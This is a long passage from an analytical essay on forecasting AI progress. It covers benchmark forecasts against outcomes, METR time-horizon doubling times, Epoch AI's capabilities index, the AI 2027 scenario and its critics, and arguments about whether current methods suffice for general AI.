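The four AI questions aren't independent, because a language model that is good at competition problems will probably also do well in a multiple-choice exam that includes mathematics. Multiplying the probabilities as if the questions were independent gives the combined outcome a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts. A chance as low as 1 in 32,000 would nearly prove that the superforecasters' probabilities were worthless. If the four outcomes always happened together, the combined chance could be as high as the smallest of the four probabilities, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The true figures lie somewhere between these extremes, so the results are evidence against the forecasters, but much weaker evidence than the multiplication suggests.

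One shared cause of the low forecasts was an expectation that spending on training would grow slowly. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the tournament's superforecasters expected it to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91.4%. Over three years, spending would grow to 1.4 times its starting level at the top of the superforecasters' range and 2.4 times at the bottom of Epoch AI's. Anyone who starts from the lower figure will tend to underestimate scores on every benchmark that improves with compute, so adding more of these benchmarks to the questionnaire would only repeat the same mistake.

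Statisticians can express this as an effective number of cases. If the errors of n forecasts all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is as informative as the average of this many independent errors:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of ten forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they tell us about as much about a forecaster's general bias as 10/5.5, or roughly 1.8, independent errors would. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) complain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field lacks resolved forecasts for measuring calibration. Correlation makes the shortage worse, because a dozen AI benchmarks in the same year provide little more evidence than a single case.

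The same caution applies when many people answer one question. If a thousand well-informed forecasters rely on the same news, they will nearly all be right or wrong together, however well calibrated each is over a lifetime of forecasts.

### A fitted curve for AI agents

The forecasters above used judgement, usually with some trend in mind. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) instead tried to use a formula to predict scores from the results of earlier models. In February 2025 they forecast how well AI agents (language models that can use tools and work through a task on their own) would do in January 2026 on three tests: SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair real software; Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks; and RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks on which the human experts' score is set at 1.

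Their method has two steps. First they fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without a fixed set of questions. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, so a model gains points when people prefer its answers. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve from the rating to the test score:

rating = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × rating + b))

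The letters a, b, c and d stand for fitted constants. Suppose a is 0.01 and today's best model scores 50%. If ratings rise 100 points a year, the best score will be 73% after one year, 88% after two and 95% after three, because the same gain in rating adds less to the score as it approaches 100%.

Using ratings as an intermediate step helps because it gives the fit more data. Only the best models of each period can be used to fit the line through time, and there are few of them, but the second step can use every model that has both a rating and a test score, including mediocre ones. The intermediate step doesn't make the formula more flexible, because putting a straight line into an S-curve produces another S-curve.

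Pimpale and colleagues backtested six variants on 38 models and six older tests. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, fitted each variant to the first group and predicted the best scores in the second, then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. The typical error (the square root of the average squared miss) was 12.5 percentage points when they predicted scores directly from dates. Using Elo ratings as an intermediate step reduced it to 9.5 points, and replacing those ratings with a weighted combination of several test scores reduced it to 8.2. Earlier researchers had found that this combination accounted for about 80% of the variation between models, which is also a good reason to expect forecasts on different tests to fail together. Pimpale and colleagues still preferred Elo ratings for the real forecast, because they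 are public for nearly all leading models.

The backtest provides little evidence of how accurate a forecast for a year ahead would be. Some of its test periods lasted only two months, and nearly all the models came from a time when developers improved their systems mainly by training them on more text. Pimpale and colleagues warned that reasoning models might invalidate the fit and that progress might then be faster than they predicted. They didn't estimate how likely this was or widen their ranges to account for it.

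They made two forecasts for most tests because scores also depend on elicitation, the effort people put into the tools, instructions and repeated attempts used with a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple set-up and 62.2% with the best public one. So a forecaster who knew exactly how good the next model would be could still miss its score by almost 30 points.

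### The curve against the crowd

A survey of 421 respondents had asked about the same three tests a little earlier. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results, so we can compare the respondents' judgement with the fitted curve. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the table uses Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts that assumed strong elicitation. They made no such forecasts for RE-Bench.

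| Test | Fitted curve, January 2026 | Survey median, end of 2025 | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the first two tests, the curve's and the crowd's forecasts had nearly the same errors, with the curve's slightly closer. On RE-Bench, the crowd's forecast was almost exactly right and the curve's was far too low. The RE-Bench comparison slightly favors the crowd, since the curve was based on scores from agents run without much effort to elicit their best performance, while the final score came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks.

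Some respondents had information that the formula left out, because OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, while the survey was open. OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the previous best score was 2%. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result of 40.7%, and the median from those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it. As with AlphaGo, people forecast fairly well once they had seen what the new technique could do.

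The organisers recruited most of the respondents through a newsletter and social media, so they weren't a cross-section of experts. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. Their optimism about AI may have made their forecasts for the year more accurate, but those who expected such machines before 2030 predicted the benchmark results no better than those who expected them later.

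The SWE-bench forecasts were too high, and flaws in the test may explain why. Epoch AI doubted this at first because earlier analyses had found errors in only 5% to 10% of the problems. Then, in February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of the 138 problems that models failed most often. According to The Decoder, the audit found that faulty checks rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the test's 500 problems. If no correct solution to those could pass, a model that solved everything else would score about 84%, below both forecasts. The real ceiling is less clear, because OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and a model can pass a faulty check if it has memorized the expected answer. Still, Pimpale and colleagues had assumed that scores could reach 100%.

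So a 6-point miss may reflect the test more than AI progress. A smaller miss would have been just as hard to interpret, since models might have reached 87% by memorizing answers.

Pimpale and colleagues' ranges held up better than their central figures. They expected agents to match the human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents did so about a year early, near the start of the range. The range spanned nearly eight years, so the outcome was likely to fall inside it. But it came from a bootstrap, which did not account for a change of technique. Pimpale and colleagues had already named that possible change, and they could have put a rough number on this model uncertainty, for instance by giving some weight to a steeper line.

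### Did the ranges widen after the surprises?

By August 2022 the Hypermind forecasters had seen the MATH result and made new predictions for June 2023. This time their range for MATH included the result, 69.6%, but the MMLU score was again far outside their range. Their median forecast for MMLU in July had been 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would give 74.2%. GPT-4 then set the MMLU record.

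Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022. His *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, which is about as good as two forecasts can look. He had listed possible sources of improvement in advance and was right about most of them, but he forgot that bigger models would also train on more data. The crowd on Metaculus did about as well at the time. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* records that the middle half of the crowd's final distribution ran from 70.7% to 79.5%, and the result was just below it. Results should fall outside the middle half of a well-calibrated distribution half the time, so this miss doesn't suggest poor calibration.

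The tournament's superforecasters did worse. In their first round, they put the 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at 55%, apparently because many of them didn't know that Minerva had already reached 50.3%. They raised their forecasts in the final round, but these still looked too low to the Metaculus crowd, which had another year of evidence. In August 2023 it estimated a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' new 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. If the superforecasters' ranges had been right, both chances should have been about 5%.

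The AI experts in the tournament had a smaller gap between their median and their 95th percentile than the superforecasters did, but their range was better placed. Metaculus gave a 15% chance of a result above their 95th percentile for MATH and 30% for MMLU, both lower than for the superforecasters. For 2024, the experts' median on MATH was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%. He set his 95th percentile at 97.5% instead of their 95%, and that small difference lowered the chance of a result above it to 7%. He credited this to his practice at calibration.

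By the 2025 survey, the ranges for test scores were about right on average. Roughly a third of respondents gave 80% ranges, and averaged over five benchmarks, about 81% of these contained the result, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. This could easily be luck, since the five tests were related and covered only one year. Epoch AI also later raised the result for OSWorld, a test of computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6%. The ranges did worse on the annual revenue of three AI companies. The median forecast was $16 billion, and only 58% of the ranges included the outcome of $30.4 billion.

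Asking more people is one way to widen a forecast's range. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between them. Since variances add, a distribution that pools all the experts has about twice the variance of a typical expert's and is about 1.4 times as wide. Someone who consults a single expert, even a well-chosen one, will usually be too confident.

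The panel's medians have still been too low at least once. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. The 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or more, and the forecast for 2030 came true at least four years early. The forecasters have usually responded to such surprises by moving their central estimates. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters surveyed in April and May 2026 both expected more impact from AI than they had nine months earlier.

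Moving a forecast's central estimate isn't always enough, even for people who follow AI closely. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews forecasts made in mid-January for all of that year. The forecast for the time horizon on software tasks (the length of job that an AI system completes half the time) already looked clearly too low by early March.

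## The turn to reasoning models in 2024 and the time-horizon trend

Two series of measurements began before reasoning models arrived in 2024 and continued afterwards: time horizons, published by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Both kept rising through the change of technique and seem to have risen faster since. A forecaster who wants to extend them has to decide whether to treat this as a trend that survived a paradigm change or one that broke upwards.

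### What o1 changed

OpenAI first released o1 as a preview in September 2024. It built the model by adding reinforcement learning on checkable problems to the usual training. The model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely.

Reasoning models improve their answers by writing out long working. A model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token, so one with 100 billion parameters uses about 10^14 FLOP on a 500-token reply and 10^16 on a 50,000-token reply. A scaling law whose only input is training compute predicts the same ability in both cases.

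Training compute also became a poor guide to which model was better. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train the weaker GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% during 2025. They say such gains came largely without bigger training runs, and take this as a sign that developers will keep discovering clever techniques. The gains are some evidence for that, but we can infer little from one discovery about when the next will come.

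### A gain that might not repeat

Forecasters first overreacted to reasoning models and then changed their minds, according to a podcast episode that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recorded in January 2026. The Metaculus forecast date for AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later.

One cause was disappointment among the many people in the industry who had expected training on mathematics and code to also improve models at tasks that no program can check. The new models got much better at mathematics and code, but they still couldn't book a flight or organise an event.

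Another cause was an argument, which 80,000 Hours takes largely from the philosopher Toby Ord, that developers could make the biggest gains only once. More than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from giving models longer to think. Developers had started from almost no thinking time, so they could increase it enormously at first, but there aren't enough chips to keep multiplying it. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute. After an attempt 30,000 tokens long, the model learns only whether it was right or wrong, whereas ordinary training on a text of that length corrects the model at every token. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning might be a millionth as efficient as ordinary training.

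Suppose ability rises with the logarithm of thinking time. If developers increase thinking time 100-fold in one year but can afford only a threefold increase in the next, the second year's gain in ability is log 3 / log 100, or about 24% of the first year's. But Epoch AI replied to Ord that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. If costs fell sevenfold and developers used the savings for more thinking, they could increase thinking time 21-fold in the second year, and the gain in ability would be 66% of the first year's. The prediction of a slowdown therefore depends heavily on how fast costs fall. Epoch AI also said that Ord's figure of a millionth was based on limited data from early reasoning models.

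Some researchers objected that the efficiency comparison covers only abilities that models already had, and so misses the new abilities that reinforcement learning adds. They said older models almost never completed software tasks that take a person more than about ten minutes, however long the models were allowed to think, while newer models often complete tasks that take hours.

The podcast's host laid out the case for a slowdown but said he wasn't confident in it. Developers had already moved from scaling up text prediction to human feedback and then to reasoning, each time as returns from the last method diminished. The overall trend can continue as long as they keep finding something else to scale up. Kay and King would want this sort of reason for trusting a trend, but it rests on three or four cases. By February 2026, after new coding models from Anthropic and OpenAI, many experts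 had shortened their timelines again.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a single scale that combines nearly 40 benchmarks and stays useful after models reach the top score on some of them. A model gets more credit for doing well on a hard benchmark, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it, so Epoch AI estimates ability and difficulty together.

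A formula that Epoch AI uses for a related index of mathematical ability shows the principle:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Let a be 1, and suppose an easy test has difficulty 0 and a hard one 3. A model that scores 73% on the easy test has an ability of 1, and a model that scores 50% on the hard test has an ability of 3. We can compare the two models even though they took different tests, if enough other models took both tests to establish the gap in difficulty.

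The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. The shape of the trend also depends partly on the choice of S-curve, since a different one would stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others.

To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a break:

index = A + B × t + C × max(0, t − t*)

B is the rate before the break, B + C is the rate after it, and t* is the date of the break. The best fit put t* in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports rates of about 8 points a year before the break and about 15 after. Extending the old rate for two years from April 2024 would have given a forecast 14 points too low, or 70% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

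Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar but smaller change in METR's time horizons, which grew 40% faster from October 2024. The size of the change in the index is less certain than the two round numbers make it seem, because the old rate depends partly on unreliable figures from before 2023. Epoch AI acknowledges that a two-line fit would produce a date for the change even if progress had sped up gradually.

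### Did reasoning models cause the break?

Reasoning models could still have caused the break in the index, even though it comes about five months before o1, because a sudden jump can make the fitted date too early. Suppose the index rose by 8 points a year until September 2024, jumped by 3 points when o1 appeared, and then rose by 15 points a year. The later line, extended backwards, meets the earlier one 3/(15 − 8) of a year before the jump, which is about five months, or April 2024. A fit that allows a bend but no jump will tend to move the bend towards this earlier date, though models released between April and September would pull it back towards September.

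Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the explanation more directly. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine learning tasks). Epoch AI then backtested the curves, judging them mainly by their forecast errors up to six months ahead, a criterion it had chosen in advance.

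On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single line did best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that developers hadn't made a focus of reinforcement learning. If the new training caused the acceleration, we would expect roughly this pattern. However, WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

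In the same few months, developers also used more compute on answers, did more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning. The data can't separate the effects of these changes, but all three are part of what people usually mean by reasoning models, so for most purposes it is fair to say that reasoning models caused much of the acceleration in mathematics and programming. The evidence for other kinds of work is much weaker.

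None of this would have helped in the summer of 2024, because forecasters need at least two reasoning models to draw the separate line. When o1 came out, they had one point above the old line, which could have been noise, a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend. Those possibilities imply very different scores two years later.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's series measures ability in units that are easier to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced it, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon is not the time an AI agent spends working, which is usually several times shorter.

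METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation now produces a figure. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task six times. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which we can write as:

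P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which the probability of success is one half, and β sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These figures imply a β of about 0.81. On the resulting curve, GPT-5 should complete about 26% of eight-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon would be about half a minute, but METR doesn't report horizons at that level because measuring them would take many more short tasks.

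The curve averages results over quite different tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a model with a two-hour horizon may fail a particular two-hour task even if it gets two attempts.

METR then plots the logarithm of the best models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

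### One series, several doubling times

The result depends on which models the line runs through:

| Source | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* | 2019 to 2025 | About 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) | From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR | From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row averages over slow and fast periods, so it will understate the recent pace if growth sped up in 2024. The last row uses fewer models, so a few lucky or unlucky measurements can change it a lot. The first version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate since 2019, which gave little sign of a break. METR did mention that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but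 *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the later figures, notes that this estimate was based on six data points.

METR's January 2026 revision also used a larger set of tasks, and METR found the trend somewhat sensitive to the mix. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the fastest rate in the table. On his private dashboard, which used METR's results up to April 2026, the writer Dror Poleg reports doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, so the difference between windows remained after the correction.

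The human completion times are a more serious weakness. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and had estimated the rest. If all its times were double the true times, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. But if the estimates exaggerate long tasks more than short ones, so that true times grow as the 0.9 power of METR's times, each apparent doubling would be 0.9 of a real one, and a doubling time of 89 days would really be 99 days.

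By early 2026 METR also had few tasks left that the best models failed. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes the METR researcher David Rein as warning, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it marked all horizons above 16 hours as unreliable.

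METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relays a report in The Information, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double every 3.6 months. This second-hand account roughly fits the earlier figures. Going from 12 hours to 40 takes 1.7 doublings, and about seven months passed between the two models, so each doubling took about four months.

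Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### From 12 hours to a working month

A common target for extrapolation is a working month of 167 hours. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the number of doublings needed is:

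log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8

At 89 days per doubling, this takes about 340 days, which gives January 2027. At 122 days (four months), it takes about 460 days, which gives May 2027. At 207 days, it takes almost 790 days, which gives spring 2028. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* had used a four-month doubling time and an earlier starting point, and arrived at the end of 2027.

The starting point matters as much as the rate. Reaching 167 hours takes 5.1 doublings if Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5 hours, but only 1.3 if it was 66 hours. At 122 days per doubling, these two starting points give dates about 15 months apart. The fastest and slowest doubling times also give dates about 15 months apart.

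Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds further delay. If the 80% horizon stays as far below the 50% horizon as it was for GPT-5, it will reach a working month about 2.5 doublings after the 50% horizon does, or 300 days later at the middle rate.

All of these dates refer to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained, clearly specified and mostly possible to score automatically. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, since someone who knows a project well would often be faster. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of people so small and unrepresentative, that we can infer almost nothing from the graph about the replacement of workers. That seems too strong, since the measure's growth broadly matches that of an index built from other tests, but he is right that a month of such tasks is not equivalent to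 a month of work in an ordinary job.

### Curves that reach infinity

Some forecasters expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially. The best-known example is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the scenario, coding agents start to speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

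One of the curves behind the forecast made each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T, then k doublings take:

T × (1 − 0.9^k) / 0.1

This table applies the formula to a starting horizon of 12 hours and a first doubling of 122 days:

| Target | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 463 days | 402 days |
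| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 900 days | 659 days |
| Forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.7 | 1,550 days | 900 days |
| Tasks of any length | No limit | Never | 1,220 days |

For the first year or so, the two curves are hard to tell apart. Later the gap between them grows without bound, because one curve's doubling times shrink so that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time of 10T.

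In June 2025 a critic writing as titotal attacked this part of the model, arguing that little evidence had been given for the curve, that it fitted past horizons badly, and that it forced an early date almost regardless of how capable current systems were. The last point follows from the formula, since 10T does not depend on the starting horizon. An AI system that can manage only 12-second tasks reaches an infinite horizon on the same day as one that can manage 12-hour tasks, if the next doubling takes equally long for both.

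A rough check supports his point about past data. Lee gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of November 2022. The horizon then doubled about 10.5 times by Claude Opus 4.6, in a little over three years. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, and the next were due to take 122 days, those 10.5 doublings would have taken nearly seven years. Someone defending the 10% pattern could say it began later, but would then need a reason for the date.

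In reply, AI 2027 accepted some of titotal's corrections and revised its model, but kept faster-than-exponential growth. An AI system that could do every task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so the curve must bend upwards if such a system ever arrives. AI 2027 also expected each doubling to need fewer new skills, as someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one. These are reasonable arguments that the curve will bend if AI reaches that level, but they don't show that it has begun to bend or how sharply it will.

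The measurements don't settle this. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. A year later, in Epoch AI's comparison, several curves that bend upwards even on a logarithmic scale predicted recent horizons well. But such curves would also look good if the slope had changed only once, in 2024. *From AGI to ASI* notes that AI systems which speed up AI research could in theory produce hyperbolic growth. It adds that frictions usually slow growth in finite systems long before it reaches infinity, and that nobody can yet say when those frictions will set in.

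### How AI 2027 has fared

The first results fell short of AI 2027's forecasts. When GPT-5's 80% horizon came out at 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter in the discussion that tdo started noted that the scenario's faster-than-exponential line reached four hours by the end of the year. Getting there would have taken more than three doublings in under five months. Another commenter noted that the best score on SWE-bench was 75%, while the scenario predicted 85% by the end of the month.

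Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had also thought it possible that 50% horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025. He estimated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. So progress was faster than before, but more reinforcement learning had not produced the very large jump that some people had expected.

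In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model. The new one put the arrival of an AI system that can do almost all software development by itself around May 2031, and superintelligence around July 2034, according to 一色's article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. The new model gave more weight to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. It also allowed for improvements getting harder to find. 80,000 Hours says that the first model had missed this effect and that including it alone delayed the dates by one or two years.

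The authors graded their forecast in February 2026. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that they judged progress to be about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario and now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. Stretching the scenario to that pace turns the 27 months from April 2025 to mid-2027 into about 40, which moves the human level to the late summer of 2028. Their new dates were later, so they had also changed something besides the pace.

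In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, for which it had access to test scores of unreleased models. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi calls this several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. His *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how the AI Futures Project and others shortened their timelines in response, though he puts the chance of superintelligence that can fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 somewhat below 50%.

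Outsiders can check only part of METR's case. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI for research, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version. METR's plot of the models' test scores over time bends around October 2025. Zvi concedes that the public models alone could instead be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the rate. The same problem arose with o1, when a jump and a steeper slope looked alike at first.

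Measurements of real work show slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or extensions of METR's chart implied. His data cover a short period and little of Anthropic's work, but they concern the kind of work the forecasts are ultimately about. AI 2027's timeline can therefore look too fast or too slow, depending on whether one judges it by test scores or by how much work researchers can hand over to AI.

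### Did the trend survive?

A forecast from early 2025 makes the disagreement concrete. In February of that year Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which METR measured a horizon of about 50 minutes. Extending it to Claude Opus 4.6, almost a year later, gives:

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| 207 days (the trend since 2019) | 2.7 hours |
| 5 months (slow end of the suspected speed-up) | 4 hours |
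| 3 months (fast end) | About 12 hours |

The measured value was about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, 5 hours, was nearly twice the prediction from the long-run trend. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison isn't exact, but a different mix of tasks is unlikely to explain a more than fourfold difference.

Growth in time horizons remained roughly exponential after developers changed how they trained and used models, which supports the view that the trend survived. A forecaster in 2023 who predicted only that horizons would keep doubling was right, even without having heard of reasoning models. But the slope changed, and the date at which AI reaches a given ability depends on the slope. An interval fitted to the earlier points would have been based on the assumption that the same line would continue, as the intervals of scaling-law fits are.

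This was mostly model uncertainty. By March 2025 METR had named the faster rate as a possibility, so anyone could have given it some weight. A forecaster who thought the old rate and a three-month doubling equally likely would have predicted either 2.7 or 12 hours, and the second would have been about right. The change was harder to forecast a year earlier. People inside OpenAI may have known enough about the work on o1 to expect it, but outsiders had no record for estimating how likely or how large it would be.

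Current forecasts face the same difficulty. If METR is right about Anthropic, the index's growth rate has roughly doubled twice in under two years. Extending the current rate assumes that it won't speed up again and that the gains from reasoning won't run out. A forecaster could instead allow for the rate to double or halve, which would turn a prediction of 15 points over the next year into a range from 7.5 to 30. But two accelerations, one of them still in dispute, are very little evidence for deciding how likely each outcome is.

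## Forecasting a paradigm that does not yet exist

Forecasters who extrapolate from time horizons or test scores assume that developers can keep improving language models until the models can do most of what people do. Several well-known researchers doubt this and think general AI needs a technique nobody has found. A forecaster who agrees with them has no trend to extrapolate, because a technique that doesn't exist has no test scores, but she can still ask how often researchers find such techniques.

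### Do present methods suffice?

Yann LeCun argues that a system can't gain a reliable understanding of the physical world mainly by predicting text. In a 2022 position paper, he proposed machines that learn how the world works largely by observing it, and that predict a simplified description of what happens next instead of every detail. Gary Marcus argues that neural networks are unreliable at abstract rules that have to hold in every case, such as those of arithmetic. He wants to combine neural networks with programs that handle symbols and rules explicitly.

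The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a bigger break. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) points out that people, unlike AI systems, can found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without outside help. He doesn't think more training or better tools will ever enable language models to do this. He thinks they get most of their power from imitating human text, while the brain has a fairly simple learning method that nobody has worked out. He guesses that a machine using that method could reach human level with a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. That would be about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of what GPT-3 took and 1/500,000 of the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor. The guess rests on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in that post.

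Steven Byrnes's view has also become harder to test. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, from early 2026, he told the podcast host Liron that the progress of coding agents would probably have surprised him if he had been forced to guess beforehand. He also withdrew his earlier word "plateau", because language models could keep improving at many things, as chess engines do at chess, without ever matching people at unfamiliar problems. The clarification is reasonable, but it means that rising test scores count less against his view than before.

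The post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, from November 2025, puts the chance of general AI by the end of 2032 at well under one in 1,000. Its main argument is that AI systems learn too slowly. DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years of the computer game StarCraft II to reach the top league, while a deliberately generous estimate for a human professional is about 23 years of practice. The post also points to the lack of any correct and novel idea from a language model in any field. Results from 2026 have since weakened that argument. The current version of *From AGI to ASI* lists several, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check.

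*From AGI to ASI* also gives the best short case for the opposite view. It accepts that scaling up text prediction alone won't produce general AI, and reports a fairly broad consensus that even today's fuller set of methods is insufficient. But it distinguishes a paradigm shift, such as a new architecture, from an evolution of present methods. Large teams are already trying to add better memory and the ability to keep learning after training, and these additions may be enough. Gradual improvements have already reduced several familiar weaknesses of language models, including their tendency to make things up.

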